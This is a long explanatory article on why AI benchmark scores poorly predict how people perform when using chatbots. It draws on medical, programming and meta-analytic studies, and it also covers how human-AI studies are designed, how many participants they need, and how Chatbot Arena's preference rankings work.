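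Small differences in wording could also reverse the model's advice. Two participants described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a bad headache, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. One called it the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told that person to go to hospital, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story. The other called it "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

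The second loss happened after the model replied. Models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance. The scoring also explains part of the fall in the final answers, because someone who lists fewer conditions has fewer chances to include a relevant one.

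The scenarios were fictional, and participants may have put less effort into them than into their own symptoms. A person in real pain can also answer questions that a written scenario does not cover. But the control group worked from the same scenarios, so the use of fictional cases does not readily explain why people with chatbots named fewer relevant conditions than people without chatbots.

### Did exam questions predict the results?

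Bean and colleagues also tested whether a medical benchmark would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios, tested each model on them, and compared the model's accuracy with its users' accuracy for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The models usually scored above 60%. Their accuracy on the questions was higher than their users' accuracy at choosing an action in 26 of the 30 comparisons, and higher than their users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30.

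Models' scores on benchmark questions about a condition were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while its users scored below 20%. Results from simulated users did not predict the human results well either.

This is strong evidence against using exam scores to decide which medical topics a chatbot can safely handle with the public. It is weaker evidence about ranking models, because the study tested only three. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation but least often when tested alone. Its lead in conversation was 6 to 8 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so this reversal is uncertain.

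In a University of Oxford statement (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi called for tests with diverse, real users, comparing such tests to the clinical trials that new drugs need.

### Exam questions answered through conversation

MedQA questions and the Oxford scenarios differ in both content and format, so either could explain the low correlation. *ChatBench* removes the difference in content by using the same questions throughout. Researchers at Microsoft took 396 questions from MMLU, covering mathematics at three levels, basic physics and moral judgement. Each question was answered by a model alone, by people alone and by people who had to chat with a model first. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and the full dataset contains 7,336 conversations. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

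In mathematics, people using GPT-4o scored significantly higher than people alone but significantly lower than GPT-4o alone. People using the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, were no less accurate in mathematics than that model alone. Across all subjects, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b when each model answered alone in free text. GPT-4o's users were only 9 points more accurate than Llama's users, and only 5 points more accurate when users had tried the question themselves before opening the chat. Someone using the model-alone scores to decide whether to pay for GPT-4o would have badly overestimated its benefit.

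How the researchers tested the model alone also affected how closely its scores matched users' accuracy. Leaderboards often require a single letter as the answer, with no room for working. Scores from that format differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points for free-text answers. A model-alone test therefore predicts users' accuracy better when it resembles normal use.

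On individual questions, though, the correlation between free-text scores and users' accuracy was only about 0.45. If adding a person had made no difference, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

One reason is that only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user began with a near-exact copy of the question, the model answered it and the user submitted that answer. GPT-4o answered some questions correctly in all 50 attempts on its own, yet more than 300 conversations about these questions ended in a wrong answer. In 43% of those conversations the model never gave a clear answer, in 21% it gave a wrong one, and in 36% the user ignored or rejected a correct one. Most of these failures therefore began with what the user typed, which was often a related question missing a crucial detail.

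Users also corrected the model. With Llama-3.1-8b, people did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%. People can therefore do better with a model than it does alone, but they have less to correct when the model is strong.

The chatbots helped overall. When participants answered a question alone and then with AI, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong. At those rates, someone who got half the questions right alone would get about 72% right with AI. The Oxford participants had no such gain over their control group, but that group could search the web, while people answering alone in *ChatBench* had only their own knowledge.

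### Doctors with chatbots

Physicians can also do worse with a model than the model does alone, even though they know which symptoms matter and can recognise a good diagnosis. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with GPT-4 and half without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

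The result depends on the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* compares that trial with another, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. Those who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Incomplete information explains part of the Oxford result, but it explains the diagnostic result less well. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used chat logs from two randomised trials to group physicians by what they typed. Some pasted in the whole case, while others pasted parts of it, summarised it or typed short queries as they would into a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores. Even physicians who gave the model the whole case did not reliably use its answer to improve their own.

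How the model presents its advice may matter more. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy. Neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

### Results across many experiments

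Single experiments may be unusual, so it helps to pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were not chatbots. The paper reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores within a group typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

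On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

The average hides two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it, with a *g* of −0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

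| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so nobody could have predicted from its score which combination of person and AI would succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in their data.

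If that explanation is right, better models will not necessarily narrow the gap. They will outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks, giving a person the final say tends to make the results worse.

### Experienced programmers in 2025 and 2026

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether strong benchmark scores predict faster work by software developers. The researchers worked at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

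Allowing AI made the developers take 19% longer on tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in machine learning and economics had predicted that it would shorten the work by almost 40%.

The experiment did not test the model alone, so it does not measure how far developers fell short of the model. It does show that developers can work more slowly with a model that gets impressive results on software benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and scored by a program, while these developers worked on projects averaging more than a million lines of code, with strict standards for contributions. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other settings or later models.

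The first study's result probably no longer holds, even for similar developers. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first study, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

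Both intervals include zero, but the true benefit is likely larger than the estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others declined to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

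### Do newer models close the gap?

The main objection to all this evidence is that the models are old, and the programming results support it. OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4o in the Oxford study, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that current models answer health questions much better. According to company data reported by CNA, they are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, which would address one of the main failures in the transcripts. Bean argues that asking for missing symptoms is partly the model's job.

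The objection is correct that the exact percentages are out of date, but newer models could improve people's results without bringing them closer to the model's results alone. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help users or only widen the gap.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an updated meta-analysis limited to generative AI, provides the broadest recent evidence. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure was −0.23 in 2024. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap has not clearly grown, but there is no sign that it has shrunk.

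This comparison has weak points. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The analysis also excludes work that has not passed peer review, so it tends to miss trials of the latest models.

Experiments with stronger models have had similar results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some novices could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the web. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. But the models alone often did better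 than the novices who used them.

Practical work was harder to improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, in which access to AI did not increase the share of novices who completed the main series of tasks. Few in either group completed it, but AI did speed up one step. People who used the models more did not do better, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the model.

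#### Trials in which AI helped more

In some trials, people with a model did much better than people alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of diagnoses by students with a language model were correct, compared with 32.4% by students without one. One of the cases was a rare disease of the blood vessels that no student in the control group identified.

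In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians with AI help came close to matching the AI alone. The 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that the system's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so its help closed about 70% of the gap between the physicians' unaided accuracy and its own.

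The physicians would still have scored higher by copying all of the system's answers. In 61 decisions, a physician started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the system's correct one. Physicians also gave up 17 correct answers when the system was wrong, mostly when they thought a source supported its mistake.

The system that produced these answers used Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that was not among the strongest of its time, while Zhang's novices had some of the best models available. The age or strength of the model therefore can't fully explain why some people do nearly as well as the model alone and others don't. The dermatology system received the complete question directly and the physicians saw a definite answer beside their own, so nobody had to describe the problem or find the answer in a long conversation. The physicians were also experts, so they were better placed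 to judge the advice.

Other recent studies also suggest that the interface matters. In one, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google researchers randomly assigned 802 American adults to prepare for a medical appointment with either an ordinary chatbot or an agent that gathered their history, helped them prioritise questions and wrote a summary. The study found that participants benefited more from the agent. Both tools used the same underlying model, so a benchmark score for that model could not have distinguished them. The study did not measure whether patients' health improved.

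A system can also lead the interview, as a doctor would. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur et al., 2026), Google's AMIE questioned patients before urgent care appointments at an American medical centre. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. The study had no comparison group, and the 90% figure does not measure what patients understood or did. But the result suggests that real patients can supply enough information when the system asks for it.

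Wording remains a problem for models newer than those in the Oxford study. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well six frontier models judged how urgently patients needed care. The models answered 81.8% correctly with the original structured prompts, but the results depended on the question's format as well as on the model.

Even if a clinician uses AI well, patients may not benefit noticeably. A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave some clinicians an AI assistant built into the medical records. Among the 9,691 patients treated in 2025, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the trial found no significant difference and no sign of harm. Because treatment rarely failed even without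 the assistant, a very accurate model could have improved the outcome only slightly.

### When a model-alone score is a fair guide

The evidence against model-alone scores comes from tasks in which a person describes the problem, interprets the reply or makes the final decision. When no one does any of these, most of the reasons for the gap disappear. For example, a company that uses a model to sort millions of documents by topic can test it on a sample of them, because the model will receive the same kind of input in use and nobody will change its answers before they take effect.

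Full delegation can also be more accurate than supervision. On the dermatology questions, accepting the system's answer every time would score higher than letting physicians decide. But a doctor may have to remain in charge for legal, ethical or safety reasons. The relevant measure is then how well the doctor does with the system, since nobody intends to use the model alone.

Many tasks fall between these cases, with people doing some parts and AI doing others. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although the experiments differed in other ways that might explain this. For such a task, a model-alone score is useful for the part the model does alone, if the test resembles that part.

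Software development is moving towards this arrangement. Some developers in METR's second study gave a task to an AI agent and worked on something else until it finished. A test of agents working alone can estimate how often they will complete such tasks, but not how long a developer will spend writing the instructions and checking the code. The developers in the study found that time hard to report.

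## How is an evaluation with people designed and scored?

Designing a human-interaction evaluation involves more decisions than designing a benchmark, including who takes part, what they would have used instead of the AI, and how long they use it. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts these decisions into three stages. The evaluator picks the harm to study, describes who will use the system and for what, and then chooses what to measure. The same stages work equally well for studying benefits.

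### The question and the comparison group

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish absolute, marginal and residual risk. For a chatbot that advises people on whether to see a doctor, the absolute risk is how often its users make a dangerous choice. The marginal risk is how much more often they do so than people who rely on something else, such as a search engine. The residual risk is what remains after the developer adds a safeguard. Only measuring the marginal risk requires a group of people without the chatbot.

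The same data can support different conclusions depending on which risk a reader has in mind. In the Oxford medical study, fewer than half of the chatbot users picked the right course of action, which is a poor result in absolute terms. The control group did about as badly, so the study found no clear marginal effect of the chatbots on that choice.

An evaluation can compare one person using AI with a team working without it. The Decoder's *AI users can match two person team performance study suggests* describes a trial in which 776 specialists at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. A company can use that result directly when deciding whether a project needs one person or two.

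### Users and tasks

Once the question is settled, the evaluator has to say whether the person at risk is the user or someone the user might harm, by accident or on purpose. The evaluator also has to decide how much expertise participants should have and how they will interact with the model. They might read its output, chat with it freely, give it orders or work with it on a shared task. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 21 safety studies and found that most had participants read finished output or chat freely. Few looked at people working with a model towards a goal, and most tested a single system or a single kind of task.

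They also sketch a study of overreliance, which here means following a model when it is wrong. Hiring managers decide whether to take on job candidates. Some work unaided, while others use a chat model that summarises applications, looks up information and scores each candidate's chance of success. The researchers measure how much the model's score changes decisions when it is right and when it is wrong, and whether the effect differs between male and female candidates. They also log follow-up questions and ask the managers whether they regret their decisions.

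The comparison group in this plan doesn't quite fit the question. Ibrahim and colleagues want to know how much overreliance chat models add compared with human decision-making, but managers who work unaided have no advice to rely on too much. Comparing against them can only show whether the model makes hiring decisions better or worse. To learn whether people follow a chat model's mistakes more readily than the same mistakes from another source, the study would need another group that gets the same scores from a colleague or a simple program.

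### Random assignment and records

People who choose to use AI differ from people who avoid it, so a study that only compares the two groups can't separate the effect of the AI from those differences. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. Researchers can randomise people, as in the Oxford study, or tasks, as METR did with its programmers. When each person works both with and without AI, differences in skill between people largely cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. But people may apply what they learn with AI to the tasks they do without it.

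The analysis should keep participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they never opened the chatbot. Dropping them would leave only people who chose to use it in the AI group, so the groups would no longer be alike.

Ibrahim and colleagues separate the outcome, such as a diagnosis or a finished article, from the interaction trace, which is the record of messages, edits and pauses along the way. Researchers need the outcome to see whether the system helped and the trace to see why. The Oxford team, for instance, learned from transcripts that participants were leaving out symptoms. Both can be measured objectively, such as by accuracy or the number of queries, and subjectively, such as by satisfaction or an expert's rating of the work.

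Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose a longer list of measures that includes what users learn, how much mental effort they spend, whether they feel in control and how well the pair recovers from misunderstandings. These matter to users, but testing more measures makes false discoveries more likely. If a system has no effect and researchers test it on 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold for significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers usually guard against this by publicly naming one main outcome before they collect data.

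### Scoring person and model as a team

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations," in which a person and a model solve a task together and receive one score. The evaluator specifies who the person is, what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how the result is scored. Their motive is economic as well as scientific. Haupt and Brynjolfsson expect developers to improve whatever benchmarks measure, and therefore expect tests of models alone to encourage systems that replace people.

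A team's score depends on how much time and computing it uses. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a summary of the project, performance with model *i* is

*Y* = *fᵢ*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the computing budget, for example in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), and *L* is minutes of human time. The person alone scores *fᵢ*(0, *L*), the model alone *fᵢ*(*K*, 0) and the pair *fᵢ*(*K*, *L*). Suppose that with a fixed *K* the pair gets 70% of tasks right in ten minutes each and 74% in twenty. Each extra minute then adds 0.4 percentage points, and an employer can compare that gain with the cost of the time.

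These three scores give two yardsticks:

augmentation = pair − person alone

synergy = pair − the better of person alone and model alone

Suppose that on 100 questions a person gets 60 right, a model gets 85 right, and the person using the model gets 75 right. Augmentation is 75 − 60 = +15, and synergy is 75 − 85 = −10. An employer should look at augmentation when deciding whether to give staff the model, and at synergy, along with any legal or ethical reasons, when deciding whether to keep a person in charge of the answers. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results also showed positive augmentation and negative synergy on average.

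Suppose the person and the model both know the answer to 50 questions, only the person knows another 10, only the model knows another 35, and neither knows the last 5. If the pair can only choose between their two answers, their score depends on the 45 questions that only one of them gets right. Someone who always chose correctly would score 95, and someone who always sided with the model would score 85. This pair chose correctly on 25 of the 45 and scored 75, ten points below the model alone. To beat the model, the person must gain more points by keeping their own answer on the 10 questions only they know than they lose by doing so on the 35 only the model knows.

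For that, the person needs some sign of which particular answers are wrong, not just the knowledge that the model is better overall. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that synergy is generally impossible if the method of combining answers uses only each side's overall accuracy. In the example, such a method would always choose the model's answer, so synergy would be zero.

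Group averages can also make synergy look better than it is. Suppose one person scores 50 alone, another scores 90, and the model scores 80. The people average 70, so by group averages, the pairs need to beat the model's 80. If each pair of person and model has to beat its own better member, the thresholds are 80 and 90, which average 85. Pairs that average 83 would show synergy of +3 by the first calculation and −2 by the second.

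#### A benchmark for pairs

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a programming benchmark based on the centaur idea. The study tested 45 experienced users of coding tools and five language models. The models alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. Augmentation and synergy are therefore both 12.22 points.

They are equal because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. A task qualified only if a widely used model solved no more than 5% of its variants and leading models each solved no more than 10%. The designers made tasks hard for models by leaving requirements vague or putting essential information in diagrams, and slow for people by adding repetitive coding. When a model alone scores almost nothing, the person is bound to score higher, so any augmentation counts as synergy. The experiment shows that skilled people can get useful help from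 a model on work it can't do by itself, but not how common such work is. The tasks would also stop serving their purpose once a newer model could solve them alone.

### Measuring a person's skill with AI

Augmentation is an average over people, and some may gain far more than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate each person's skill working with AI separately from their skill working alone. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each person received.

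The method works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Zero means a 50% chance, and higher values mean a better one. In simplified form, the model is

log-odds alone = *θ* − *d*

log-odds with AI = *κ* + *m* − *d*

where *θ* is the person's ability alone, *κ* is their ability when working with AI, *m* is the contribution of the particular AI model and *d* is the difficulty of the question. Someone with *θ* = 0 who faces a question with *d* = 1 has log-odds of −1, or a 27% chance of answering correctly. If *κ* and *m* add up to 2, the same person has log-odds of +1 with AI, a 73% chance. Two people with the same *θ* can differ in *κ*, so they can do equally well alone and unequally with the same chatbot.

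Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People with high ability when working alone still did best with AI, but people with low ability gained most. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but by the definitions above they are augmentation, because the comparison is with the person alone. The pairs may still have done worse than GPT-4o would have done by itself.

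*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl wrote with Fernando Rosas, reports that letting *θ* and *κ* differ improved the statistical model's predictions by about five times the margin of uncertainty (one standard error). This is good evidence that they are separate abilities. Help from AI also mattered more on hard questions. People went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with AI on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest.

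People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not merely copying its answers. This is closer to synergy in the strict sense, but the same caution applies as for *CentaurEval*: the model by definition fails these questions alone, so it is easy to outperform on them. Some of the gain may also come from seeing a question a second time. A comparison with a control group that answered twice without AI would show how much.

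Theory of mind, which predicts *κ* but not *θ*, also seems to matter from moment to moment. Riedl and Weidmann found that users got better replies at times when they took more account of the AI's perspective. People may therefore be able to learn the skill, but nobody assigned participants to have more or less of it, so other traits might explain the link. Riedl and Rosas also write that AI gives no benefit to people whose theory-of-mind score is zero. The estimate for such people is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. Since the gain on questions the AI couldn't solve was 0.80, the data are compatible with a fairly large benefit or loss for these users.

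### How many people a study needs

Detecting a small difference in a study with people takes a great many participants. Suppose that 40% of people choose the right course of action with a search engine, and a developer hopes that a chatbot raises this to 45%. If each person makes one choice, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

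where *p*₁ is 0.40 and *p*₂ is 0.45. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often a study finds an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Filling in the numbers gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

The study needs about 1,530 people per group, or 3,060 in all. Testing three chatbots against one control group takes about 6,100 people, which is only enough to detect differences of at least five points between each chatbot and the control group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42.5% takes about 6,080 people per group, while detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes 385.

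The same formula helps readers interpret studies that found no significant difference. With 600 answers per group, as in the Oxford study, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight points. That study found no significant difference between chatbot users and the control group in choosing an action. This is strong evidence against a large benefit, but the study could easily have missed a benefit of three or four points.

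A study needs fewer participants if each one answers several questions, but the reduction is less than proportional because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person answers *q* questions and the correlation between their answers is *r*, the study needs 1 + (*q* − 1)*r* times as many answers as it would with one question per person. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, so the study needs about 2,900 answers per group, which 290 people can supply. Short quiz questions allow this large reduction in participants, but it is harder to achieve when each task takes an hour or the participants are surgeons.

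Checking whether the effect differs between kinds of user requires even more participants. If a chatbot helps experts by five points and beginners not at all, detecting that difference takes roughly 12,000 people in total, about four times as many as detecting a five-point effect for everyone with the same power. Critics of benchmarks say differences of this kind matter most. A study with a few hundred participants that finds no difference between experts and beginners is usually too small to show whether one exists.

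### Problems that all such studies share

Participants often act out a situation that isn't theirs, and they may try less hard than they would with a problem of their own. Small payments for right answers, like those in *ChatBench*, give people a reason to try but can't reproduce fear or urgency. Researchers can address this more fully by studying people who use the system for their own purposes, for instance by giving two versions of a live product to random halves of its users. Usually only the company that runs the product can do this. Real use also comes without known right answers, so to find out whether a chatbot's medical advice was right, researchers may have to follow patients until a doctor makes a diagnosis.

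Participants may also guess the aim of the study and behave as they think they should. A person who suspects that the topic is gullibility will check a chatbot's claims more carefully than usual, and one who likes the researchers may try to produce the result they want. Researchers can withhold the hypothesis and avoid revealing which model a participant has, as Jahani and colleagues did with image generators, but they can't hide whether someone is using a chatbot. A false cover story can disguise the aim, but this deception needs ethical approval and a full explanation afterwards. Asking people at the end what they thought the study was about identifies some who guessed, although the question may prompt a guess.

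Most researchers recruit participants where it is cheap and quick. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that online recruitment platforms produce samples unrepresentative in race, geography and technical skill, and that research in general draws too heavily on rich Western democracies. They recommend recruiting in more regions and from groups that studies usually miss. Quotas can match a sample to the population on age, sex and education, but not on traits that nobody recorded, such as how comfortable people are describing a problem in writing. About half of the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed compared groups of users, often only after collecting the data, when it was too late to recruit enough people from each group.

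Short studies miss what people learn and what they stop doing for themselves. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have paid too little attention to how people get better at working with AI. If they are right, a single session may underestimate the benefit of AI, and it may also underestimate the harm if users check the AI's work less over the weeks. Following people for longer would help, but some will drop out, and those who remain are likely to be the ones who got on well with the system.

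The longer a study runs, the more likely developers are to replace the model before the results appear, or to change it unannounced while the study is running. Ibrahim and colleagues want shared protocols and software, such as CheckMate, a prototype platform that records people's conversations with language models, so that researchers can repeat a study quickly on a new model. They also suggest standard reports of the model, design and sampling, like those that medical journals expect for clinical trials. Models with downloadable weights help too, since researchers can keep an exact copy. But a team that repeats a study can't just reuse its old control group, because the public's experience with AI changes along with the models. Recruiting a new one can be hard, as METR found in its second study, when many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

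Some experiments would also be unethical, such as assigning depressed participants to a chatbot that is likely to make them worse, even though this might be the most direct way to measure the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest preparing participants beforehand, explaining the study to them afterwards and, where the risk is still too great, analysing records of past conversations instead. Explaining the study may not fully undo a change in belief or mood. Past records let researchers study real harm without causing any, but they leave cause and effect unclear. If heavy users of an AI companion are lonelier than other people, the companion may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Researchers can also study milder versions of a harm that soon wear off, but these effects are small and so need the largest samples.

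### Cheap tests first

Because of these costs, even people who want far more evaluation with human participants would keep tests of the model alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation. Developers would screen every model with ordinary benchmarks, use inexpensive substitutes for real users while improving how the model works with people, and save studies with real participants for systems close to release.

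Screening models with tests that don't involve people can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model and wants to detect a five-point improvement over a control group. Testing all 20 with people would take about 32,000 participants. If screening reduces the 20 to two, the study needs about 4,600. A model that can't recognise a stroke from a complete description is unlikely to help someone who describes it badly, so there is little reason to test that model with people.

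Screening can also remove the model that would work best with people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate on its own sometimes made the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. Command R+, the weakest of the Oxford chatbots at naming conditions on its own, may have been the best at it in conversation. A developer who sent only the top scorer to the next stage would miss such a case. It is safer to use the screening test as a minimum standard and advance several models that pass, including some that work in different ways, to the study with people.

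## Can users' own ratings show which system serves them best?

Asking people which of two answers is better costs far less than measuring how they fare with a model. The method needs no answer key, so it works for poems, travel plans and personal advice. Many people will vote unpaid if they can use the models for free. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023. Its organisers later renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena.

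*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor types any request and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. The paper reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the site's first nine months. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single exchange.

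### From votes to a ranking

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each AI model a single strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B. Equal strengths give each a 50% chance.

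Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds, so *a* − *b* is 1.10 and *b* − *c* is 0.41. If C's strength is set at zero, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.50. Users have never compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.50)), or 82%, of the votes. If users do compare them and A wins only 70%, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly. The method then picks the strengths that make all the votes, taken together, most probable.

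The leaderboard converts strengths to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A would lead B by 191 points, and B would lead C by 70. Small leads mean little, since a model 20 points ahead of another should win only 53% of the votes between them.

Giving each model a single score also hides disagreement between voters. If half of the voters choose model A over model B 80% of the time, and the other half choose B over A just as often, the two models get equal scores even though each group has a clear preference.

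Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by giving a sample of the same comparisons to graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each and looked up the facts. Voters agreed with these experts on 73% to 83% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who overlooked factual errors. They also expected the site to attract mainly hobbyists and researchers, and they note that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

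### Voters become harder to please

Chatbot Arena's ranking shows which model people prefer, but not whether they are satisfied with either. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

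The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so people's standards rose without changing which model they preferred. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language and difficulty of the requests, but the public records don't include the requests, so people may also have started asking for things these models handled badly.

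Because of this drift, a fall in satisfaction does not show that a product has got worse. A developer can correct for the drift by having the same people judge a few unchanged models at the same time.

### A dispute over the leaderboard

Companies advertise their Chatbot Arena rankings, so they have a reason to seek high scores by any permitted means. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say the treatment of those models there prompted the study.

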